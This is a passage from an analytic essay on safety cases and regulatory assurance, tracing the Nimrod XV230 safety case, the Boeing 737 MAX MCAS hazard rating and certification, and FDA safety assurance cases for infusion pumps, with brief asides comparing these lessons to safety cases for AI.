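If he was right, every part involved worked as its designers intended, as the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out. An engineer who looks only for parts that might fail will not find this kind of hazard. Finding it requires knowing that the duct runs hot in flight, that the tank sometimes overflows, and that the fuel can reach the duct. Experience in service had already shown that fuel could escape from this valve and re-enter the aircraft further back.

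### Who wrote the safety case and who signed it

Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. By the review's figures, which Pennington quotes, work on the Nimrod's safety case lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, assessing designs it had inherited from its predecessor, British Aerospace. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the ministry's group responsible for the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

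BAE left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning that nobody had decided what to do about them, and 30% "unclassified", meaning that nobody had rated the risk. Many of the entries had only a vague recommendation for further work. Some hazards were both open and unclassified, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct.

BAE presented its work to the project team and QinetiQ at handover meetings in 2004. According to Haddon-Cave, its representatives gave the impression that they had completed the task properly and that the others could sign it off. He found that they deliberately concealed how many hazards were still open or unclassified. BAE later accepted full responsibility and apologised. Its apology, in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, is much milder than his finding and refers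 to "failings in our application of our internal processes and procedures".

The listeners could have found the gaps by reading the reports. But the project team had given the job to a relatively junior person whom it did not supervise adequately, and it did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, then signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

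Each organisation could assume that another was doing the checking. The project team was buying the safety case from BAE, which knew the design best, and also had approval from QinetiQ as an independent adviser. But QinetiQ had never clarified its role, and the team had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. BAE could expect the project team, as its customer, to resolve any open issues.

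Approval from three organisations is much stronger evidence than approval from one if each checks the safety case separately. Suppose a careful reader misses a given error one time in ten. Three readers working separately would all miss it one time in a thousand. If the second and third rely on the first, the error still gets through one time in ten, even with three signatures.

The project team was also part of the ministry's logistics organisation, which was under financial pressure and trying to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave thought that such targets had displaced airworthiness as the priority. A 1998 report had already warned that the Nimrod's resources were shrinking while the demands on it increased, and that an old aircraft needed highly attentive management.

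### From "open" to "tolerable"

The project team then had to rule on the hazards that BAE had left open. It rated H73 "tolerable", but Haddon-Cave says the hazard plainly was not. The Military Aviation Authority explains in its manual that the safety case's reasons for thinking a fire unlikely did not match the aircraft.

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
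| The cross-feed duct was in use only while the engines were starting | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A leak from a fuel coupling was "improbable", at one in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

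Mechanics would have known about the leaks, and aircrew would have known when the duct was in use. The safety case was written without enough information from either group. Staff at RAF Kinloss, where Nimrods were based, did not know the safety case existed. The only computer terminal with full access to it was at BAE's site in Chadderton.

In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Work on the safety case finished four months later without anyone recognising the danger.

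Even after the accident, people disagreed about the terms used to judge the risk. The coroner at the inquest recommended grounding the fleet until certain repairs were made. Haddon-Cave rejected this because he thought the coroner had misunderstood ALARP.

### What the handover left out

BAE handed over a set of reports and a spoken account of them, and the project team and QinetiQ relied mainly on the spoken account. The ministry needed the information to decide whether it could accept the risk of flying the aircraft, and the number of unresolved hazards mattered more to that decision than almost anything else in the reports.

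BAE's account did not include that number. Its reports still listed the open hazards, and an engineer who finds an entry marked "open" knows that there is work left to do. But BAE's summary made the unfinished work sound finished. A manager who hears that the reports are complete gets no warning that the analysis in them may be incomplete.

If Haddon-Cave is right, BAE's managers knew that their customer had the wrong impression and chose not to correct it. The Nimrod example therefore only partly fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which people who use a technical claim are more certain of it than those who produced it. The project team was too confident, but its distance from the work was only part of the reason, because the people closest to the work had withheld their doubts.

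As the customer, the ministry could also have refused to sign and sent the work back. But its team had not read the reports carefully, so that power was of little use. The crews and mechanics had the best information and the most to lose, but they had never heard of the document and so could not object to it.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave attributes much of this carelessness to the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this thought they were only writing down what they already knew.

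The flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed. The RAF had already lost Nimrods to bird strikes, a stall, and a fire that the crew could not put out. The aircraft had also changed, so flights before 1979 could provide little evidence about a hazard that later modifications helped to create. As with the failed attempts on model M's filters, a clean record only sets an upper limit on the risk. Even 100,000 hours in the aircraft's final form without a catastrophic fire could not support a risk estimate as low as one in a million.

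Haddon-Cave calls the result "paper safety", meaning documents that reassure people without making anything safer. In the review he complains that consultants who may never have seen an aircraft write long safety cases partly to justify their invoices. He adds that auditors tend to check whether people followed the process, but seldom whether the argument is any good. Eight years after the review, he warned the nuclear industry about paper safety in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

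Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call a safety activity "probatively blind" if it gives people more confidence than its findings about real problems can justify. The rating for H73 relied on a fire-suppression system that did not exist, so it did not meet regulators' usual assumption that work done to demonstrate safety would also have revealed any danger. Rae and Alexander treat differences in belief between organisations as a separate problem, so their concept fits this rating better than it fits the handover meetings. They also warn that beliefs which look unreasonable after an accident were probably rational to people who did not know what was coming, which is a reason for some caution about Haddon-Cave's charges of incompetence and cynicism.

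The American safety engineer Nancy Leveson made a more basic criticism in 2011. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, cites her as a critic who thinks safety cases may do harm even apart from their cost. She argues that they are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to discount the rest. People asked to argue that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons to think so, and may stop once they have enough. They have less reason to ask a mechanic how often the couplings leak than people asked to work out how the aircraft could catch fire. Haddon-Cave has a similar worry, and describes safety cases as "self-fulfilling prophesies". Critics have since raised the same objection to safety cases for AI.

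Confirmation bias explains only part of what happened to the Nimrod. BAE's engineers left hazard H73 open, so they had not persuaded themselves that it was harmless. The bias is a better fit for the project team's later decision that H73 was "tolerable". The team had to close a long list of hazards on an aircraft it already believed to be safe, and it expected that answer.

### Bad practice or a bad method?

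Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lay with the people who wrote and accepted this one. Haddon-Cave largely agrees, since he thinks a proper safety case would have saved XV230. He also recommends Tim Kelly's article on how safety cases go wrong, published in January 2008, nearly two years before the review. One of Kelly's examples is a neat diagram in which the author claims to have dealt with every identified hazard and cites the hazard log as evidence, even though the real position is less straightforward. Kelly also thinks that organisations often overlook the skill needed to criticise a safety case, although they recognise that writing one takes skill.

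Defenders of safety cases can also point out that engineers introduced the design flaws between 1969 and 1989, when military aircraft did not need safety cases, and that the airworthiness checks used before 2002 failed to remove them. Abolishing safety cases would not by itself have made anyone notice the hot pipe.

Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases at the University of York, reject some criticisms of them as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever produce a safety case at the end of development. But they accept confirmation bias as a credible objection and describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. That evidence consists largely of interviews, literature reviews and detailed anecdotes about successful projects.

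This makes the appeal to bad practice less convincing. If supporters blame every failure on the method's users, no accident can count against the method. Haddon-Cave's view that a better safety case would have prevented the fire is plausible, because the necessary facts were available, but nobody can test it. Habli and colleagues want researchers to compare rival theories of how safety cases affect engineers' work, including some that are quite negative. The Nimrod accident supports the narrower criticism that a safety case needs a reader who is able and willing to reject it, and that requiring someone to write a safety case does not provide that reader.

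### The risk case

The ministry's response to the accident included a second Nimrod safety case, for which consultants charged more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Haddon-Cave proposed instead that the ministry bring the work in-house, concentrate on the most important hazards, and call the result a "risk case". The new name was meant to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists his six principles, which form the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

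The government accepted other parts of the review. In December 2009, the Defence Secretary told the House of Commons about plans for a new military aviation authority and changes to the management of airworthiness (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry reviewed the idea of risk cases and rejected it, without giving the ministry's reasons. The Ministry of Defence's guidance still describes the safety case as best practice, partly because an assessment of risk is already at its core. Officials who took that view would have seen little need to replace safety cases with risk cases.

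The new authority dealt with many of Haddon-Cave's criticisms but kept the name "safety case". It reprints his list of shortcomings in its manual and tells operators, who understand the aircraft, to identify and manage the risks themselves. The RAF still uses safety cases. The German university HAW Hamburg (2025) advertised a lecture by an engineer working on part of the safety case for a new Chinook helicopter.

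Changing how people write safety cases has been harder. The authority found that many were still collections of evidence, with nothing connecting that evidence to the claim that the aircraft was safe. In October 2016, seven years after the review, researchers it had commissioned to study the problem were still recommending that its regulations define a safety case as an argument.

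## The Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard rating passed between engineers, regulators and courts

The Ministry of Defence could have found the Nimrod's open hazards by reading the reports it had bought. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, had incomplete and outdated information about Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. Boeing kept some of its most important assumptions in internal documents, and its safety assessment of one system covered an earlier version of that system.

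The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people on board. In both, false readings from a sensor set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

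An American aircraft manufacturer shows that its design complies with many separate regulations, partly through a safety assessment of each system, rather than writing one overall safety case of the British kind. Like a safety case, these assessments contain claims, evidence and assumptions, and people in other professions have to rely on them.

### How a hazard rating works

Engineers begin by listing a system's failure conditions, which are the ways it could go wrong and affect the aircraft. They rank each one by how severe its effects would be, and the worse the effects, the rarer the condition has to be.

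| Rank | Typical effects | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or clearly smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Very small safety margins, perhaps a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

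The rank also limits the design. No single failure, however unlikely, may cause a condition ranked catastrophic, so designers have to add a second sensor or some other protection.

The rank often depends on what the pilots do. A fault may only be major if they notice and correct it in seconds, but the same fault could destroy the aircraft if they don't. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes a Boeing email from 2014 about what would happen if MCAS stopped working. "With annunciation, failure is minor," meaning with a warning light or message, and without one the failure is major. Boeing considered giving MCAS its own light, then decided to use the existing light for the speed trim system, which it regarded as including MCAS.

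A rating such as "major" is therefore partly a prediction about human behaviour. Someone who receives only the rating cannot tell what the engineers predicted, or why.

### How Boeing rated MCAS

Boeing put larger engines on its existing 737 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. There was too little room for the engines under the wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In one test manoeuvre, a tight high-speed turn, pilots felt less resistance as they pulled back on the control column, which FAA rules do not allow. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

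Boeing's engineers also had to rate the effects of MCAS activating when it shouldn't. They rated these "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in a more extreme part of the aircraft's flying range. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, examined the calculation for the hazardous case. The team reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had multiplied the probability of a system failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in that part of its range. This meant that a system that failed once in 10,000 hours would meet the limit of 1 in 10 million. The team objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this sort of calculation.

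Boeing also assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one second to recognise the problem and three to react. These numbers came from FAA guidance for test pilots. A test pilot who triggers a fault on purpose knows what is coming, so the guidance requires a minimum pause before the pilot corrects it. The review team thought manufacturers were using this pause to predict how quickly an airline pilot would respond to a real fault, which in effect treated the minimum as an upper limit.

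The team found no studies that supported the numbers. The three-second figure dated back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected. But a manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if that time was less than one second.

Boeing had some evidence against the assumption that pilots would respond quickly. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing never shared this with the FAA, its customers or their pilots. This one response shows that the hazard rating depended heavily on response time, though not that most crews would be slow. If Boeing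 had accepted that an ordinary crew might take ten seconds, it would have had to treat the condition as catastrophic, and it could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

At first MCAS was only for high-speed manoeuvres, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, and extended MCAS to deal with this. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

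MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. At that rate, a single activation would have moved it this far before the pilot responded:

| Pilot's response time | With the 0.6-degree limit | With the 2.5-degree limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | About 1.1 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Under the old limit, MCAS would have stopped moving the stabiliser after about 2.2 seconds, before Boeing assumed a pilot would respond. A slower pilot would have faced a faster aircraft, but the stabiliser would have moved no further. Under the new limit it kept moving for more than nine seconds, so the four-second assumption mattered much more after the redesign than when Boeing first relied on it.

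MCAS could also activate again after the pilot had countered it. Boeing concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully undo each movement before the next. On Lion Air flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

Boeing considered whether the redesign affected safety and decided that high speed was still the critical case, so the safety assessment did not need updating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this assessment covered the software requirements only up to revision C, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The review team saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later revisions.

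A separate Boeing analysis covered combinations of failures. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it included only the worst combination, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. The engineers already considered this catastrophic, so they did not update the analysis when they added MCAS. But MCAS made a false reading from a single sensor more dangerous, and this simpler, more common failure occurred in both accidents. The analysis did not show the increased danger because it had not examined that failure on its own.

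### From Boeing's engineers to the FAA

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Under Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing had a unit of about 1,500 people, some of whom approved documents and judged compliance on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, to cover five families of Boeing aircraft. The FAA delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans at the start and more later. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own staff, then delegated those too.

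The person who checked Boeing's work for the FAA was therefore often another Boeing employee. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to this in principle, since regulators around the world delegate, and the manufacturer's staff have expertise that a regulator needs. It was more worried about limits on how those employees could use their expertise. There were signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on them. They had to try to solve difficulties inside Boeing's unit before involving FAA specialists, and they had to give the unit a summary of any conversation with the FAA.

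Boeing also gave the FAA too little documentation. It submitted a summary of its hazard assessment too late for the FAA to influence the design, and kept the detailed analysis, including important assumptions about pilots, in internal "coordination sheets". Boeing had written many of the other documents by revising those for the previous 737, so descriptions of MCAS were scattered among them. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the changes to MCAS, including its greater power to lower the nose. Several FAA engineers told the Inspector General that they did not get a full picture of how MCAS worked until January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played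 down MCAS*.

People disagree about whether Boeing hid MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found minutes of a 2013 meeting where Boeing employees worried that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Boeing told the committee in reply that its staff had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had called it new. The committee's staff accept that Boeing did not hide the system's existence, but think the company played it down.

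Boeing's reply could be accurate and still leave out what FAA engineers needed to judge the hazard rating: how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, that it relied on one sensor, and that it could activate repeatedly. The committee found that Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX also did not know about the single sensor or the repeated activations when he approved the design.

According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the Inspector General also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that gaps in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The House committee's staff were harsher, concluding that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed if an aircraft could comply with the rules and then crash twice in five months.

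### From the certification engineers to the pilot-training group

A different part of the FAA, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much training pilots need when they move to a new version of an aircraft. Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to need little extra training for the MAX, and no simulator sessions.

On 30 March 2016, the MAX's senior managers approved the redesign of MCAS. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove all mention of MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing justified the request by saying that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". This reasonably described the original system, which worked only in extreme high-speed manoeuvres, but not the redesigned one.

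The Inspector General found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but that key certification engineers and the staff responsible for training did not, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). Asking whether "the FAA" knew is therefore misleading, because the staff who knew were not the ones who had to decide what pilots should learn.

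The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the training group could not have realised how much information it was missing. This is worse than knowing that a description is incomplete, because people who know that can ask for the rest. The review also found no formal process for getting every discipline to agree before information was removed from the manual.

In the safety assessment, the engineers relied on pilots to correct an unwanted MCAS activation, but the training group then approved a manual that did not tell pilots about MCAS. The training group's own pilots knew more about airline operations than the certification engineers did, so they would have been well placed to question the four-second assumption had they known about it.

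An accurate flight manual could have helped pilots recognise MCAS, but it would not have changed the design and might not have been enough. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the manual that told crews how to deal with a stabiliser that moved without a command. The Ethiopian Airlines crew still lost control four months later. The review team points out that if a crew cut the electrical power before restoring the stabiliser's position, they had to turn a wheel by hand, which became harder as the aircraft went faster.

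### From the FAA to the criminal courts

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. It agreed to defer the prosecution and drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms, which included paying more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group about the range of speeds at which MCAS worked. The charge did not concern the four-second assumption, the single sensor or the outdated safety assessment.

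This account of what had gone wrong was much narrower than the one in the engineering reviews. Conspiracy to defraud requires dishonesty towards someone, and prosecutors could identify particular statements to a particular group of officials. It would have been much harder to base a fraud charge on the omission of an analysis that Boeing's engineers had sincerely thought unnecessary.

In October 2021 a grand jury indicted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737. Much of the case against him concerned messages from November 2016. He had discovered in a simulator that MCAS was active at low speed, and told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. Prosecutors argued that from then on Forkner knew the truth and kept it from the FAA to save Boeing money. His lawyers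 said that Boeing's engineers had failed to tell him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat.

The judge dismissed two of the six counts before the trial. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted Forkner of the other four, all of wire fraud, after deliberating for less than two hours.

In the case against the company, the same judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled in October 2022 that the people killed in the crashes were legally victims of Boeing's crime. He reasoned that if Boeing had not deceived the training group, the FAA would have required better training, airlines abroad would have adopted it, and the pilots could have saved the aircraft. In May 2024, four months after a panel blew off another MAX in flight, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor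 rejected the deal that December, partly because of how the parties planned to choose an independent monitor.

In May 2025 the department changed course and agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested about $1.1 billion, including a further $444.5 million for the victims' families. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said he did not think dismissal served the public interest, but concluded that he had no power to refuse on that ground. Some of the families then asked a federal appeals court to reverse the dismissal. By then, nearly nine years after the FAA certified the MAX, no trial court deciding a criminal charge had examined whether Boeing's hazard rating was sound.

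### An unsound assumption and a knowing deception

An engineer who reads Forkner's message learns that a regulator received false information. For safety purposes, that is enough to require someone to correct the information and check every decision that relied on it. For a jury in a fraud trial, "unknowingly" may be the most important word in the message, because the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Forkner meant to deceive and was not repeating a falsehood in good faith.

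Whether a safety assumption is sound and whether someone lied to a regulator are separate questions. Engineers may honestly rely on an assumption that is badly wrong, as Boeing's may have done with the four seconds, and someone may lie about a system that turns out to be safe. A conviction would not have shown that the assumption was unsound, nor did the acquittal show that the training group had been properly informed. The same distinction would matter if a state sued an AI developer over its statements about model safety.

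Splitting work among many people makes it harder to prove that anyone knowingly deceived a regulator. One group at Boeing assumed how quickly pilots would respond, another changed the software, and a third dealt with the officials responsible for training. Each might have known only part of what made the final description misleading. A company could therefore give its regulator a seriously false account without any employee lying.

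Prosecutors could obtain private messages and demand penalties, while the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an engineering review, could only recommend changes. But engineers who fear prosecution may write down fewer of their doubts, and a safety assessment depends on having those doubts on record.

### Judging the people who build aircraft

Ten years before the MAX's grounding, Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, explained why the FAA relied so heavily on manufacturers. He argued that modern aircraft are too complicated for a regulator to assess fully, even with unlimited money. His example is the seemingly simple test of firing dead birds into a running engine. Engineers must choose the birds' speed and the part of the engine to hit to represent the worst likely collision. The FAA chose 200 knots, arguing that a faster bird would put less stress on the fan blades, but an airline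 pilots' association doubted this. Settling such a dispute requires judgement that comes from working closely with engines, and the people with that experience mostly work for manufacturers.

The FAA therefore appointed experienced employees of the manufacturers to act on its behalf. By 1993 government auditors estimated that it delegated between 90% and 95% of its regulatory activities. Downer thinks the agency kept a useful job, which he calls "second-order" regulation. It judged whether the people assessing the aircraft were competent and honest, rather than assessing the aircraft itself. FAA staff had what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, so they could follow engineers' conversations and learn whom other engineers trusted. Downer expected the FAA to hear if important people had serious doubts about a design.

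Critics call this arrangement regulatory capture, meaning that an industry controls its regulator. Defenders reply that manufacturers have their own reasons to build safe aircraft, because crashes ruin sales. For example, a series of DC-10 accidents in the 1970s and 1980s badly damaged the plane's manufacturer. Downer finds the defenders' argument credible but incomplete, since a company that has staked its future on a new aircraft is also under pressure to finish it on time and within budget.

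The MAX case supports his description of the regulator, since the FAA depended on Boeing's staff and could not have read everything they wrote. It gives much less support to his hope that the regulator would hear about serious doubts. A test pilot had experienced a catastrophic result in 2012, and the FAA did not hear of it. Boeing's rules for contacting the FAA also made it harder to have the informal conversations that second-order regulation depends on.

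A change in delegation may be part of the explanation. In the system Downer described, the FAA chose the individual representatives, although manufacturers usually nominated them. Under the scheme Boeing used for the MAX, the FAA authorised the company's unit and the company selected the people in it, so the regulator was judging the organisation rather than the engineers. Congress partly reversed this in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individuals as well, a remedy that Downer's argument would support.

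The MAX case also suggests that he put too much weight on knowledge that only insiders can have. Boeing could have written the crucial facts about MCAS on one page: its limit was 2.5 degrees, it used one sensor, it could activate repeatedly, and Boeing assumed pilots would respond in four seconds. FAA engineers would not have needed years at Boeing to see why these facts mattered together. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have made the design safer.

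Downer could fairly reply that the page is easy to write only after two accidents have shown which facts belong on it. A regulator with thousands of documents still has to decide which engineers to question and which answers to trust. That is a reason to judge people as well as technology, and the FAA did too little of either with MCAS.

Before the MAX could return to service, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, instead of accepting Boeing's assumption. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" those tests.

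## The US Food and Drug Administration: infusion pumps and devices that learn

The FAA learned too late what Boeing had assumed about pilots. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has twice asked companies to set out this kind of reasoning before it lets a product onto the market. In 2010 it began asking makers of infusion pumps for safety cases. More recently it has invited makers of machine-learning devices to describe in advance how they will change their models. Both kinds of document come from engineering, and FDA reviewers have to use them to answer questions set by device law.

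### Why FDA wanted safety cases for pumps

An infusion pump delivers drugs or other fluids to a patient at a controlled rate. FDA's white paper *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* counts about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with these pumps from 2005 to 2009, and 87 recalls. FDA placed 70 of the recalls in the middle of its three categories of seriousness. More than 500 of the reports concerned deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). A report doesn't prove that the pump caused the harm, but the recalls show that many pumps had faults.

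The most common problems included software errors, confusing controls, broken parts, flat batteries and failed alarms. Some manufacturers had reported the cause as "unknown", but later analysis traced many of these cases to design flaws that the companies could have corrected during development.

In April 2010 the FDA published draft guidance that asked infusion pump manufacturers for a safety case, which it calls a "safety assurance case". FDA (2014) describes this draft as a "special control", a type of requirement that US law sets for medium-risk devices. The final version, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, followed in December 2014 and is only a recommendation. It defines "should" as "suggested or recommended, but not required" and says that manufacturers may choose another approach.

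### As safe as what?

Infusion pumps usually reach the American market through a "510(k)" notification, named after a section of the device law. The manufacturer must show that its pump is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. If the two differ in technology, the data must show that the new pump is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

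A safety case argues instead that a system is safe enough. Suppose an old pump delivers a dangerous overdose once in 100,000 infusions, and a new pump does the same. The new pump is as safe as its predicate, but a hospital could reasonably think both too dangerous. The old pump may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older one, so nobody may ever have asked whether the rate was acceptable. Conversely, a pump that takes instructions over a wireless network might cause fewer overdoses than its predicate but raise a different question of safety, such as whether an intruder could alter the dose.

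FDA dropped the comparison from its definition of a safety case. FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a statement justifying the paperwork, described an argument that a pump is "comparably safe for its intended use". The final guidance, eight months later, describes an argument that the pump "adequately addresses hazards". FDA still recommends the safety case as a way to decide whether a new pump is substantially equivalent to its predicate, so it uses an argument about the new pump alone as evidence for a comparative decision. It also asks for a table comparing the two pumps.

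FDA gave a sensible reason for this in its April statement, arguing that a reviewer will probably miss something important unless the manufacturer shows systematically how its design differs and how that affects safety. The method works best when both pumps have safety cases, because the reviewer can then compare them hazard by hazard, but a predicate from before 2010 probably has none. It is also unclear what a reviewer should do if an excellent safety case reveals a serious hazard that the predicate shares.

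### Three ways to give an overdose

The example below uses over-infusion (delivering too much of a drug, or delivering it too fast) to show what FDA wanted manufacturers to write. The causes come from the guidance, but the safeguards and evidence are illustrative.

| Cause | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The pump is far above the patient and a valve breaks, so gravity drives the drug in | A second clamp that closes by itself | Bench tests at the greatest likely height, with the valve deliberately broken |
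| The keypad registers one press as two | Software that ignores a second signal within a fraction of a second | Tests of the software and of worn keypads |
| A nurse enters 55 millilitres an hour instead of 5 | A library of drugs with a maximum rate for each, and a warning above it | A trial in which nurses program the pump in a simulated ward |

The claim is that the pump adequately addresses over-infusion when its intended users operate it. Besides the material in the table, the argument must explain why each test is good enough. FDA asks manufacturers to justify the result they count as a pass, and to trace every hazardous situation to a safeguard tested in the final design. It also recommends a separate argument, often called a confidence case, that the list of hazards is complete.

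The nurse's mistake is the hardest of the three causes to argue about. If the nurse means to enter 5 millilitres an hour and the library's limit for the drug is 20, the pump will catch an entry of 55 but not one of 15. The safeguard also fails if the nurse dismisses the warning. According to FDA, users do this because they see so many warnings that they stop reading them, or because the limit doesn't suit the patient and they have to work around it.

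If 60 nurses take part in the trial and all of them correct the mistake, the manufacturer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 nurse in 20 would miss it. This applies only to conditions like those in the trial, where no nurse has already dismissed 30 warnings that day. Like Boeing's hazard rating, the argument depends on a prediction about the user, but here a reviewer can see the prediction and ask for better evidence. FDA's reviewers also check arguments against reports from pumps already in use.

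### The first submissions

FDA thought manufacturers' first attempts at safety cases for infusion pumps had "not been particularly successful", according to The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010). Richard Chapman, who headed the FDA branch that reviewed the pumps, acknowledged that preparing safety cases was slowing submissions (The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*). The Gray Sheet's *FDA, Industry Discuss Regulatory Impacts Of Infusion Pump Safety Steps* reported that industry speakers at an FDA workshop expected stricter requirements to reduce recalls but also to delay safer designs.

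FDA and commenters gave very different estimates of how much work a safety case took. The agency first estimated 56 hours, one for each hazard in its draft, and later doubled this to 112 (FDA, 2014). One commenter informally asked manufacturers, whose answers averaged 12.83 person-months and went as high as 36. At 160 hours a month, that average is about 2,050 hours, or 18 times FDA's revised figure. Another commenter estimated 560 hours for an experienced team.

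FDA kept its own estimate, objecting that the first commenter had not said how many hours were in a month and that the second had included work that other rules already required. In FDA's view, most of the effort went into finding and dealing with hazards, which manufacturers should have been doing anyway. The agency valued the remaining hours at the wages of marketing managers and lawyers, which came to $7,280 per submission.

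Much of this gap probably comes from different ideas of what a safety case is. FDA counted only the time needed to write up a finished analysis, while the companies also counted the time spent on the analysis. But if the companies had already finished the analysis, their first safety cases should have been better. Either the analysis had gaps, or turning it into an argument was harder than FDA supposed.

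Some engineers were also unsure what the argument added. In MedTech Spectrum's *From Infusion Pumps to Algorithms*, an engineer who had to build a pump's safety case in 2017 recalls wondering what it could add to the existing design documents, risk files and test reports. Eubanks and Masters (2011), in *Assurance Cases*, presented the safety case to fellow engineers as "a new form of requirements traceability matrix", a table linking each requirement to the test that checks it. The comparison is a good introduction for people who already use such tables, but a matrix can show that a company tested its overdose warning without explaining why testing it with 60 nurses was enough.

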